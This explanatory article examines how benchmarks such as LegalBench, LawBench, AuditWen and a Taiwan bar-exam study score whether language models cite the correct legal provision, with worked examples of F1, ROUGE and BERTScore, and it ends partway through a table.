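# Testing whether specialised language models give the correct legal basis: benchmarks built from professional work

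## What a legal basis is and how specialised models are tested

Large language models are computer programs that answer questions and draft documents. Over the past few years, universities and companies have adapted them for work that depends on law, such as audit, legal practice and regulatory compliance. Professionals in these fields usually have to give the legal basis for a conclusion, meaning the law, regulation or other authority that justifies it on the given facts. Researchers test how well models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answers and a scoring rule.

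An auditor in a Chinese city finds that the works bureau split a road project into three contracts with one builder. Each contract was below the threshold for public tender, although the whole road cost enough to require one. The auditor must determine which rule the bureau broke and which rule sets the penalty.

The governing statute is the National People's Congress' *Tendering and Bidding Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 3 lists the construction projects that require a tender, including those that use state funds. Article 4 forbids splitting such a project into parts or otherwise avoiding the tender, which makes it the basis for the finding. Article 4 contains no penalty, so the auditor also has to find the right article in Chapter V, on legal liability.

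*AuditWen* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a Chinese language model for auditors, also describes a need for two legal bases, one for classifying a problem and another for punishing it. One of its training examples pairs two articles of China's Securities Law. Under Article 199, a company that breaches Article 90, on soliciting shareholders' rights, faces a warning and an order to correct the breach. An answer that cited only Article 90 would be accurate but would not give the basis for the penalty.

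### Authorities, their ranks and their numbers

An authority is any source of law that a professional can cite, such as a statute, regulation, court decision or official guidance. A provision is a numbered unit inside a law or regulation, such as an article, a paragraph or a point in an annex. Authorities differ in rank, and a sound legal basis often needs authorities of more than one rank.

The road contract illustrates this. Article 3 of the statute leaves the exact scope and the threshold to a government department, subject to approval by the State Council, China's cabinet, so the auditor cannot prove from the statute alone that this road needed a tender. The State Council's *Regulation on the Implementation of the Bidding Law of the PRC* (2019), which ranks one level below the statute, specifies that "construction projects" in Article 3 includes goods and services related to the construction.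 Cities add their own rules. For instance, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress (2004) revised local bidding regulations that are based on the national law and adapt it to Shenzhen's circumstances.

Official guidance, in which an agency explains how it interprets a rule, ranks below these, as do an organisation's internal rules. Internal rules bind only people inside the organisation, but they can still be the correct basis. Huang and colleagues give the example of a company's internal auditor, who may base a finding on the company's internal control manual, which has no penalty clause. An external auditor looking at the same facts may cite the Accounting Law and the Criminal Law. Both can be right, because the correct basis depends partly on who is asking and for what purpose.

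Lawyers in different countries also look first to different sources of law. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) point out in *LegalBench* that an American rule may come from the Constitution, a federal or state statute, a regulation or a court opinion, and that the rule in California may not be the rule in New York. In their example, the Supreme Court held in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* that a company's "principal place of business" is where its senior officers direct the company. Chinese judges, by contrast, must base their decisions on the articles of statutes, as Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) explain in the paper on LawBench, a benchmark for Chinese law. So the correct legal basis in a test may be the name of a case in one country and a statute with an article number in another.

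A reader can check a citation of "Article 4" against one sentence of the bidding law, but "This breaches the bidding law" gives them nothing to check. Smaller units matter too. Article 3 has separate points for large public infrastructure, projects with state money, and projects with foreign or international loans, and the auditor's choice of point determines which fact the evidence has to establish. Article numbers can also change. On 23 June 2026 legislators gave a first reading to a draft revision of the law with 79 articles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls law revision to improve bidding oversight, curb corruption* (2026). If a revision changes the numbering, "Article 4" may no longer be the right answer for contracts signed afterwards, and any benchmark that expects it will need a new answer key.

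### Domain models and benchmarks

A general language model learns from text on every subject. A domain model has been trained further for a profession, or equipped with that profession's sources and tools. Fei and colleagues list several Chinese examples. The makers of one version of LaWGPT took a general model, continued its training on 500,000 court judgments, and then trained it on instructions paired with good replies. Most of the others are general models that went straight to training on legal questions and answers. Further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as these instructions or questions, is called fine-tuning.

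The alternative to more training is retrieval, in which software searches a database of laws and cases and gives the model the passages it finds before the model answers. Fei and colleagues thought in 2023 that retrieval could not replace what a model had learned in training. They reasoned that nothing could guarantee the search would find the right provision, and that a model without basic legal concepts could understand little of the passages anyway.

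A benchmark consists of inputs, such as a description of facts and a question, and for each input a reference answer that its makers hold to be correct. Every model receives the question in the same standard wording, called the prompt. A scoring rule, or metric, then gives each output a numerical score by comparing it with the reference answer. The choice of metric depends largely on whether the task is closed or open.

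In a closed task, such as "Does this clause give a party the right to audit the other's books?", the test's makers fix the possible answers in advance. The model chooses a category, answers yes or no, or marks a phrase in a text, and a short program can check the result. In an open task, such as "What did the bureau do wrong, and on what legal basis?", the model writes free text, and many different texts may be acceptable. Researchers have graded open tasks with scores for similarity of wording, human markers, and other language models that follow a checklist.

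A list of provisions falls between the two. The model writes freely, but a program can pull out the article numbers and compare them with the expected ones. The usual measures are precision, the share of the given answers that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that are given. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer for the road contract contains four provisions: Article 3, Article 4, the penalty article from Chapter V, and the article defining construction projects in the State Council's regulation. A model cites Articles 3, 4 and 5 of the statute. Article 5, on openness and fairness in tendering, is not in the reference answer. Two of the three citations are right, so precision is 2/3, or 0.67. The model found two of the four expected provisions, so recall is 2/4, or 0.50. F1 is 2 × 0.67 ×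 0.50 ÷ (0.67 + 0.50), about 0.57.

The harmonic mean keeps a model from scoring well just by listing many provisions. A model that listed fifty provisions, including all four expected ones, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.08. The plain average of the two is 0.54, while F1 is 0.15.

However, F1 weights all articles equally. A second model that cited Article 3, the penalty article and Article 5 would also score 0.57, although it had left out the rule that the bureau broke. To an auditor, that omission is worse than a missing definition. Citing Article 5 also lowers the score as much as citing a completely irrelevant article would, even though a reasonable auditor might mention the duty of openness in a report on this contract.

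### LegalBench and LawBench

LegalBench is one of two benchmarks from 2023 that set the pattern for much of what followed. Guha and colleagues built its 162 English-language tasks with contributions from lawyers and legal scholars. They published a call for tasks in August 2022 and vetted the submissions for legal correctness. Some tasks came from existing public datasets, which the team often reshaped heavily. Others came from previously unreleased data that legal scholars had coded by hand for earlier research, and contributors wrote the rest for the project. Each task has at least 50 samples.

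Most of the tasks ask the model to choose from fixed answers. Of these, 112 have two possible answers, 35 are multiple choice, and 8 use several categories. Only 7 tasks ask the model to generate text. The subject matter is also narrow, with 58 tasks on contracts and another 58 on corporate law.

The tasks follow the steps that American law schools teach: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it, reach a conclusion. The set also includes tasks on interpreting legal texts and on legal argument. Guha and colleagues grade conclusions only on whether the model's outcome is correct. For application, they also ask for an explanation and grade it against an answer guide, once for whether it is free of errors and once for whether it contains analysis. In their example, Alice sells Bob a bike, and the model must decide whether the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in American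 states, applies to the contract. An answer that the code applies because it governs goods earns the mark for correctness. To earn the mark for analysis, the model must add that a bike is a good.

The prompt for that task contains the rule, so the model never has to find the authority. Only 5 of the 162 tasks test recall of rules. Two of these deal directly with citations. In one, the model supplies the citation for a legal quotation, and in the other it judges whether a proposed citation is right.

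LawBench comes closer to the auditor's problem because article numbers are central in Chinese law. Fei and colleagues assembled 20 tasks, most of them from existing Chinese material, including datasets from legal AI competitions, questions from a legal examination dataset and answers from a legal advice website. Students with a legal background helped choose the statutory articles for a recitation task. For one dataset, ChatGPT had written scenarios and questions to fit given legal provisions. Fei and colleagues selected 5,000 pairs with accurate answers by hand and used 252 of them in the test.

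Three of the tasks score knowledge of provisions, each in its own way:

| Task in LawBench | What the model gets | What it must produce | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article recitation | An article number | The text of the article | Similarity of wording |
| Article prediction from facts | The facts of a criminal case | The numbers of the articles that apply | F1 |
| Article prediction from a scenario | A scenario and a question | The article that applies | Similarity of wording |

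A small program extracts the article numbers used for the F1 score in the middle row. It splits the reply at the Chinese list comma, converts Chinese numerals to Arabic ones, and keeps the first number in each piece. If a model cites paragraph 2 of an article, the program keeps the article number and drops the paragraph number. It also does not record which statute the model named. This is tolerable here because all 500 cases fall under criminal law, but the road contract needs both a statute and a regulation, so an article number alone would be ambiguous.

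Fei and colleagues ran 51 models on LawBench, nine of them specialised in law. Legal fine-tuning usually improved on the base model, but general models took the top six places. The researchers thought this was probably because the legal models were built on weak base models. As LawBench measured them, reciting articles and giving usable answers were quite different skills. Fuzi-Mingcha, a legal model, scored 25.22 on reciting articles, well ahead of GPT-4 at 15.38. On four-option questions about basic legal knowledge, it got 7.8% right, against 55.2% for GPT-4. Random guessing would get 25%, so the low score is probably partly due to the form of its replies, since the scoring rule marks any reply that mentions more than one option as wrong.

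### Scores in late 2026

The models of 2023 are long out of date, but LegalBench is still in use. The evaluation company Vals AI runs it on new models and had covered 149 by 1 October 2026. On that date, its *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56% accuracy, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The model in 38th place scored 84.07%. A Gemini model from March 2025 scored 84.32%, so the top score rose by about four points in a year and a half, despite rapid progress elsewhere. The benchmark has little room left to separate strong models. Because its tasks have been public since 2023, the training data of newer models may also include some of the answers.

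A score of 88.56% means that a model classifies clauses, answers yes-or-no questions and applies rules well when somebody else has framed the question. It is weak evidence that the model can do the auditor's task, because a model can get nearly all of that score without naming any authority. Guha and colleagues also acknowledged that they left out long documents and every question on which reasonable lawyers disagree, and that they tested each step of legal reasoning separately, whereas real work requires all the steps in sequence on the same facts.

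### When the authority is wrong

Court decisions are the best-documented evidence of what happens when a model gets the legal authority wrong. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such decisions since April 2025. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

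The number of cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and he told Robert that the total is not large, all things considered. His database is deliberately narrow and, as he explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, does not cover all fake citations. An audit report that cited the wrong article would appear in it only if the matter reached a court and the judge remarked on the error.

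Rule-makers have also responded. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they name "exist and are accurately cited". Existence is the easier of the two to check. Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes American court records, matches each kind of mistake with a way to catch it. A free lookup tool catches a case that does not exist. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, catches one that a court has since overturned. For a real case that does not support the point in the brief, Hicks lists only a careful read of the case.

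## An audit benchmark scored by similarity of wording

Huang and colleagues, most of whom work at Nanjing Audit University, released the Chinese audit model AuditWen in October 2024 with a benchmark of about 5,000 test items. They distinguished the legal basis for a finding from the legal basis for a penalty. In one task, which is almost exactly the road contract problem, the model reads an audit finding and recommends the laws that apply. They graded these recommendations by how closely the wording resembled a reference answer. Several newer benchmarks check the citations themselves, and AuditWen's results help explain the change.

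### From auditors' needs to test items

Huang and colleagues began with three groups of situations in which an auditor might use a language model. The first is legal work, where an auditor has working papers (the notes and evidence collected during an audit) and wants to know what the problem is and which laws make it a problem. The second is answering questions, such as what a term means, what a provision requires, or which documents to collect when auditing a construction project. In the third, the model is an assistant that pulls names out of documents, does simple calculations and drafts reports.

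They broke these needs down into 15 tasks at three levels:

| Level | What the model does | Test items | Origin of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Extracts the names of problems, laws and organisations; sorts phrases into categories | 3,503 | People labelled them |
| Paragraph | Answers questions about provisions | 505 | GPT-4 wrote them |
| Paragraph | Defines terms, summarises findings, recommends laws, suggests audit procedures | 620 | Extracted from documents |
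| Document | Analyses risks in a case; drafts a report | 83 | Extracted from documents |

The task sizes add up to 4,711, although the paper gives a total of 4,941. Three quarters of the items belong to closed tasks on single sentences or phrases. Legal recommendation, which Huang and colleagues describe as auditors' primary need, has 224 items, less than 5% of the test.

The texts came from Baidu's online encyclopedia, public audit textbooks, published laws and other public websites. Some were structured accounts of audits that listed the problem, the method and the law behind the penalty. The legal recommendation items come from these accounts, so the reference answer is the law cited in the published case. These finished accounts are presumably much tidier than the working papers an auditor starts from.

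Huang and colleagues split laws and regulations into single provisions and had GPT-4 write a question and answer for each, which produced more than half of the training examples (15,774 of 29,908). To check the quality, they used BERTScore to measure how similar each pair was to the provision behind it. Over 80% of the pairs scored above 0.8 and another 19% scored between 0.7 and 0.8, which they took as a sign of high quality.

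The check shows that GPT-4 stayed close to the wording of the law, but an answer can do that and still leave out something important. The paper prints the Securities Law example twice, once with only the warning and the order to correct the breach, and once with a possible fine of up to 500,000 yuan as well. The shorter version may have been abridged for printing, but an auditor given it as an answer would not learn about the fine, even though every word of it matches the longer version.

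### Sorting the names of laws

Two of the sentence-level tasks involve laws. In the extraction task, the model marks the phrases in a text that name an audit problem, an organisation or a law. AuditWen scored an F1 of 0.512, compared with 0.108 for GPT-4 and 0.140 for Qwen-7B-Chat, the general model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned to make AuditWen. Each model's prompt included five worked examples (five-shot).

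In the classification task, the model gets the name of a law or regulation and chooses its category from a list. Without examples in the prompt (zero-shot), AuditWen classified about 164 of the 218 test items correctly (an accuracy of 0.752), and GPT-4 about 139 (0.637). These scores are easy to interpret because each answer is either right or wrong.

AuditWen's lead depends on the form of the prompt. With five examples in the prompt, its accuracy fell to 0.431, while GPT-4's rose slightly to 0.647. Huang and colleagues suggest that AuditWen makes better use of general patterns and so relies less on examples. A simpler explanation is that its training prompts contained no worked examples, so the longer prompt was unfamiliar.

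The task is very different from finding a legal basis, because a model can put the Tendering and Bidding Law under the right heading even if it cannot state that Article 4 forbids splitting a project.

### How ROUGE compares two texts

Huang and colleagues scored legal recommendation, an open-ended task, with three automatic metrics that each compare the model's answer with the reference answer.

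The oldest is ROUGE, which Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), designed for grading summaries. It measures how many of the reference's words turn up in the answer:

ROUGE-N = word sequences of length N shared with the reference ÷ all word sequences of length N in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this series by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the answer gives precision. Users can report recall alone or combine it with precision.

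Lin's own example shows how little ROUGE scores depend on meaning. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the two candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only one word pair with the reference, "the gunman". ROUGE-L scores them 0.75 and 0.5, so the candidate that reverses who killed whom still gets half of the maximum score.

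The same thing happens with legal citations. Suppose the reference answer for the road contract is: "The bureau breached Article 4 of the Tendering and Bidding Law by splitting the project." It has 15 words, counting the numeral as a word. Two models answer:

- Model A: "The bureau breached Article 5 of the Tendering and Bidding Law by splitting the project."
- Model B: "Dividing the road into three contracts violates Article 4 of the Bidding Law."

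Model A gives the wrong article but shares 14 of the reference's 15 words, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 14/15, or 0.93. Model B gives the right article but shares only seven words with the reference ("the" twice, "Article", "4", "of", "Bidding" and "Law"), so its recall is 7/15, or 0.47.

| Answer | Article | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Wrong | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
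| Model B | Right | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

Using F1 instead of recall would change little, as Model B would rise to 0.50 and Model A would stay at 0.93. Each word counts for a fifteenth of the score, so the word an auditor would check first counts no more than "the".

Chinese text has no spaces between words, so a program has to divide it up before ROUGE can count matching words. Huang and colleagues used a program called jieba and loaded it with a dictionary of audit terms. The division affects the score, because getting a law's name wrong counts as one wrong word if the dictionary treats the full name as one word, but can count as five if it splits the name into five.

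### BERTScore and BARTScore

Counting words also penalises good paraphrases, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) set out to fix in *BERTScore*. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". Two older word-matching metrics rated "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

BERTScore compares meanings, or an approximation of them, in four steps:

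1. A language model converts every token (a word or piece of a word) in both texts into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it.
2. A program computes the cosine similarity between each reference token and each answer token. A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.
3. For each reference token, the program keeps the highest similarity it found. The average of these is the recall. Doing the same from the answer's side gives the precision.
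4. F1 combines the two.

Suppose the reference is "breached Article 4" and the answer is "violated Article 5". BERTScore might pair "breached" with "violated" at a similarity of 0.85, "Article" with "Article" at 0.98, and "4" with "5" at 0.90. Recall is the average of the three, 0.91. These similarities are invented, but a high value for the two numerals is plausible because both are small numbers in the same position in the same sort of sentence. BERTScore would therefore give Model B from the road example more credit than ROUGE does, but would probably still fail to penalise Model A.

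Zhang and colleagues tested the metric on machine translation and image captions, where it agreed with human judgments better than earlier metrics did. A translation with one slightly wrong word is usually still decent, unlike a citation with a similar error.

BARTScore, from Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, uses a language model in a different way. It measures how probable one text is when the model has just read the other. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes it as an average over the N tokens of the answer:

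BARTScore = (1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens, reference)

Yuan and colleagues describe several directions for scoring an answer. The probability of the answer given the reference corresponds to precision, the probability of the reference given the answer to recall, and the average of the two to an F score.

Probabilities are below 1, so their logarithms are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. On legal recommendation, AuditWen's BARTScore was −3.406 and GPT-4's was −3.661. Taken as average natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of about 3.3% and 2.6% per token, which have no obvious meaning to an auditor. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (2025), a paper on assistants for chip designers, calls the raw scores difficult to explain and rescales them against the score the reference gets when compared with itself.

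### What the legal recommendation scores can support

AuditWen beat GPT-4 on all the measures for the 224 legal recommendation items:

| Measure | GPT-4 | AuditWen |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.275 | 0.530 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.083 | 0.386 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.151 | 0.442 |
| BERTScore | 0.677 | 0.785 |
| BARTScore | −3.661 | −3.406 |

These scores show that AuditWen's answers looked more like the reference answers. Even combined, they can't be used to work out how many of the 224 answers named the right law.

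BERTScore needs particular care, because its values bunch together. In theory it runs from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues observed that in practice the values fall in a much smaller range, and they proposed a correction. They form a million pairs of random sentences that have almost nothing in common, take the average score b of these pairs as the floor, and rescale:

rescaled score = (score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

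Huang and colleagues mention no such correction, but their scores seem to need one. GPT-4 scored between 0.634 and 0.694 on all ten open tasks, which range from defining a term to drafting a complete audit report. It seems unlikely that GPT-4 was equally good at all ten. Assuming a floor of 0.6, the scores of 0.677 and 0.785 on legal recommendation would become 0.19 and 0.46. The ranking would stay the same, but 0.677 would no longer look like a decent score.

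Scoring explanations by similarity of wording can hide large differences in how well models find errors. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took financial statements of S&P 500 companies and had GPT-4 insert errors, such as a missing row or a wrong total. Models then had to find and explain the errors. In cases with a single error, GPT-4 located the faulty entry 73.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 41.8%. Yet their explanations received almost the same BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference text, at 0.878 and 0.869.

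The choice of metric can also change which model ranks higher. On the questions about provisions, AuditWen scored higher than GPT-4 on BERTScore (0.723 to 0.665) but lower on BARTScore (−3.480 to −3.424).

### The advantage of a familiar style

AuditWen's training data also included 1,567 legal recommendations that Huang and colleagues had extracted in the same way as the test items, so the model could learn how such answers begin, how they phrase a citation and how long they run. GPT-4 was tested zero-shot on these items, with no examples of the format. An answer that follows the usual formula for citing a law shares many words with the reference answer even if it leaves out the law's name.

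Huang and colleagues partly acknowledge this, crediting the gains to domain knowledge as well as the instruction templates, the size of the training set and the model's grasp of audit's typical writing style. Two other tasks suggest that style matters a good deal. On questions about the type and objectives of an audit, AuditWen had a BERTScore of 0.907 against GPT-4's 0.634, and on a miscellaneous group of questions, 0.900 against 0.635. AuditWen probably scored this high by reproducing stock phrases almost word for word.

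AuditWen may instead have been better than GPT-4 at identifying the right laws. Its largest relative lead on legal recommendation is in ROUGE-2, where it scored more than four times as high, and the full names of the right laws would produce many matching word pairs. The published scores fit either explanation. Extracting the names of the laws from each answer and counting the correct ones would have shown which was right. LawBench already had a program that did roughly this for article numbers in 2023.

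The benchmark has one check on how well the training carries over to a new task. Huang and colleagues kept the classification of audit phrases out of the training data and used it only for testing, with 1,578 items. The fine-tuned model, AuditWen, did worse on this task than its base model, Qwen-7B-Chat. AuditWen's F1 was 0.612 zero-shot and 0.716 five-shot, compared with 0.710 and 0.734 for Qwen-7B-Chat. GPT-4 had the best five-shot F1, 0.816.

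An outside competition gave similar results. *A Report on Financial Regulations Challenge at COLING 2025* (Wang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes its nine tasks, which mostly concern American and European financial rules. The AuditWen team entered a version of Qwen-7B-Chat fine-tuned on its audit data, under the name Audit-FT, and came fourth of six teams with a score of 0.361. Two general models that the organisers included for comparison scored higher, Llama 3.1-8B at 0.536 and GPT-4o at 0.636.

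The task closest to citing a legal basis was giving the web address of a named regulation. Audit-FT's accuracy was 0.0062, roughly one right answer in 160, and GPT-4o's was 0.2050. Only the term-definition task used BERTScore. Audit-FT scored 0.536 on it, ahead of Llama's 0.513 and close to GPT-4o's 0.552.

The comparison put AuditWen at a disadvantage, since the model was built for Chinese audit work and the rules were unfamiliar to it. The results therefore don't show that it performed badly on the work it was built for. They do suggest that training on Chinese legal and audit texts had not produced a general ability to find legal authorities, and that the model's weakness showed least on the wording metric.

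### Two auditors and one reference answer

Internal and external auditors can correctly cite different authorities for the same finding, which would be a problem for even a perfect measure of similarity. Huang and colleagues call this difference the primary challenge in recommending laws. Their response is a schema that summarises the problem from the case description and links it to the relevant clauses of laws and regulations.

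The schema helps organise the training data, but the scoring still compares each answer with a reference. If the reference for a finding about unrecorded cash cites the Accounting Law, an internal auditor's correct answer that cites section 3 of the company's internal control manual shares hardly any words with the reference. The correct answer would score about the same as a wrong answer of the same length.

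In 2004, Lin noted that a text can have several good summaries, so ROUGE can compare an answer with several references and keep the best score. A benchmark could store one reference for the internal auditor and one for the external auditor. This would avoid marking down a correct answer, but it would also accept the manual as the answer for an external auditor who needed a statute. Stating the auditor's role in the question would be better, because only one of the two references would then be correct.

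### Audit and compliance benchmarks since 2025

The audit benchmarks that followed mostly moved to answers that a program can check exactly. Wang, Liu and colleagues made citation a separate stage in their test on S&P 500 statements. After explaining an error, the model has to cite the accounting standard that the statement violates. A search program then finds standards in a database, and the score depends on whether the expected one is among them. With GPT-4, the expected standard came first in 26.2% of cases and was in the top five in 51.5%, while its explanations of the same errors had a BERTScore of 0.878. The low citation scores depend on the search program as well as on what GPT-4 knew.

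Other audit benchmarks test skills an auditor could use, but not finding the legal basis. *FinAuditing* (2025) uses real company filings in XBRL, a format that attaches a standard label to each figure. It measures how often a model's list of suggestions includes the right item. On one task, GPT-4o's list did so in 9.09% of cases, even with 20 suggestions. *FinVerBench* (2026) inserts numerical errors of controlled size into such filings to measure how large an error must be for a model to detect it. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) tests whether models can sort misconduct into known patterns of fraud, using restated accounts and enforcement releases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

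Citations play a larger part in benchmarks for compliance, the work of keeping an organisation within the rules. *EADC* (2026) has 190 test items. The tested model has to supply a legal basis only if a judge model finds that it has identified the compliance problem. The citation counts if it names the same law or regulation as the reference answer. Wording doesn't affect this score, but that only partly solves the problem of the two answers about the road contract, because Article 5 would count as much as Article 4. Missed problems are also left out of the score, so a cautious model that identified ten problems out of 190 and named the right law for each would have perfect coverage.

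*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) deals with rules at several ranks that refer to one another, as the bidding statute and its implementing regulation do. Its benchmark uses national regulations on research and development and measures whether a system retrieves every provision a question needs. The system must also link each rule in its answer to a source. Existing systems already scored close to the maximum on a set of American health privacy rules with a flat structure, so Ju and Lee argue that the task is hard because of the layered structure.

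The closest modern counterpart to AuditWen's fine-tuning experiment concerns European banking and securities law. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,138 questions that firms and others had put to two EU regulators, with the regulators' official answers. The researchers fine-tuned a small general model, Llama 3.2-3B, in several ways and graded the resulting models' answers to 100 held-out questions. Three language models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and citation quality. A program also extracted the laws and articles in each answer and computed F1 against those in the official answer.

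Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, produced the highest overall mark from the three language models acting as judges, 2.281 against 1.959 for the untuned model. It also produced the worst citation F1, 0.181 against 0.245. The tuned model wrote longer answers with 5.11 citations each, while models tuned by other methods gave between 1.59 and 1.93. Most of its gain came from coherence and citation quality, and its accuracy mark rose by only 0.023.

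The three judge models barely shared a standard for citation quality. One pair's agreement on it was 0.014, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.682 on accuracy. Rakhmasari and colleagues conclude that judge models treat a dense list of references as evidence of good sourcing.

AuditWen may have gained from fine-tuning in a similar way, by learning the look of a well-sourced answer, but nobody can check this from similarity scores. As in the road contract example, citation F1 penalises a relevant extra provision as much as an invented one, so the 0.181 does not show how many of the extra citations were false. To find that out, Rakhmasari and colleagues had to go through examples of the answers.

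## Taiwan bar examination questions scored for answer and provision together

AuditWen's scores could not show how many answers named the right law. This is easier to count when each question has one governing provision, as many bar examination questions do. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) used questions from Taiwan's bar examination to score the answer and the cited provision together. Liao, who works at Taiwan's Ministry of Justice, tested four models and found that they often chose the right option without citing the right law. They also cited the right law while choosing the wrong option.

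### Questions, reference provisions and matching rules

Liao began with 240 four-option questions from the 2022 and 2025 examinations, half on civil law and half on criminal law, and dropped two civil-law questions with extraction errors. For the remaining 238, Liao took the correct option and the governing provision from two independent commercial solution manuals, then checked them against Taiwan's official database of laws. The provision had to exist, address the legal issue in the question, and be the most directly applicable to the correct option. Neither manual contradicted the answers or provisions Liao kept.

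Gemma 4 31B, LLaMA 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6 Flash each answered every question five times, which gave 4,751 usable responses, although from only 238 questions. The main prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and did not mention citations, but the models cited statutes anyway, as the solution manuals do. In civil law, the share of responses containing an article number ranged from 70.7% to 96.4% across the models.

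A program with fixed rules, the matcher, extracted the name of the code, the article number and any paragraph or item. A response scored a hit if at least one of its citations matched the reference provision. The rules deal with several traps:

- The program compares whole numbers, so Article 27 does not match Article 271.
- A response may name the Civil Code once and then list several articles. The program can carry the name over from the text just before.
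- Taiwan's codes contain appended articles, such as Article 1101-1, which legislators inserted without renumbering the rest. Article 1101 and Article 1101-1 are separate provisions, and neither matches the other.
- If the reference provision is a whole article, a citation of any paragraph in it counts.

The last rule is lenient because it accepts the right article even when the cited paragraph is wrong. Article 1146 of the Civil Code, for example, lets heirs claim restitution when someone infringes their right of inheritance. According to *Restitution of the Right of Inheritance*, a newsletter from the law firm Lee and Li, paragraph 1 grants the claim and paragraph 2 ends it two years after the heir learns of the infringement, or ten years after the death. If a question were about the time limit, a response citing paragraph 1 would still count as a hit. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark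 of errors by legal agents, treats a correct article with the wrong paragraph as a separate type of error.

### Four possible outcomes

Scoring the answer and the provision together gives four outcomes. The table shows the percentage of each model's responses in each:

| Field and model | Right answer, provision cited | Right answer, provision missed | Wrong answer, provision cited | Wrong answer, provision missed |
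|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal: Gemma | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
| Criminal: LLaMA | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| Criminal: GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
| Criminal: Qwen | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| Civil: Gemma | 8.2 | 63.1 | 2.7 | 26.0 |
| Civil: LLaMA | 2.0 | 40.5 | 5.6 | 51.9 |
| Civil: GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 | 32.7 | 3.7 | 59.2 |
| Civil: Qwen | 41.1 | 33.6 | 12.1 | 13.2 |

Accuracy on an ordinary benchmark is the sum of the first two columns. Gemma's civil-law accuracy is 71.3%, but 63.1 percentage points of that come from responses that don't cite the reference provision.

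On Question 42 of the 2022 civil-law paper, Gemma chose the right option in all five runs but never cited the reference provision, Article 1146. One run cited Articles 1101, 1122 and 1123, another cited 1103, 1129 and 1130, and a third cited 1101-1, 1129 and 1212. Seven of the ten possible pairs of runs had no article in common. Thirteen of the 15 citations across the five runs were within 50 article numbers of 1146, so a reader who knew the code only roughly might not have noticed anything wrong.

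A model can cite the right provision and still give the wrong answer, as an inheritance question from another Taiwanese benchmark illustrates. All 13 models tested in *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) got it wrong. A parent gave one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other NT$1.5 million to open a shop, then died leaving NT$3 million. Article 1173 treats some gifts as an advance on the inheritance. Only the shop money counts here, so the son who studied gets half of NT$4.5 million, or NT$2.25 million. Eleven models chose NT$1.5 million, the result if both gifts count. A model would get this result if it cited Article 1173 but applied it to both gifts.

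In Liao's criminal-law figures, models were hardly more likely to cite the reference provision when their answers were right. Gemma cited it in 34% of its right answers and 42% of its wrong ones. The figures were 40% and 40% for LLaMA, 39% and 36% for GPT-4o-mini, and 65% and 67% for Qwen. For these models, a correct answer is almost no evidence of a correct citation. This comparison is a better test of whether the two are related than the mismatch columns, where large numbers don't by themselves show that they are unrelated.

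Some answers may have been marked wrong because of their format. Liao counts a response as wrong if its answer tag is malformed, and LLaMA's criminal-law accuracy fell from 68.8% when it gave only an answer to 46.0% when it also had to reason. Either the reasoning led it to wrong answers or it often failed to format its answer properly. Either way, LLaMA's 21.7% in the third column may be higher than its grasp of criminal law would suggest.

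### Asking for the provision directly

In a separate test, Liao removed the answer options and asked the models which article applied to the core issue. They could list up to three provisions in order of importance. Liao calls this statutory retrieval, but the models had to answer from memory, without a search tool.

The measure is Hit@k, the share of questions for which the reference provision is among the first k suggestions:

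| Model | Civil Hit@1 | Civil Hit@3 | Criminal Hit@1 | Criminal Hit@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
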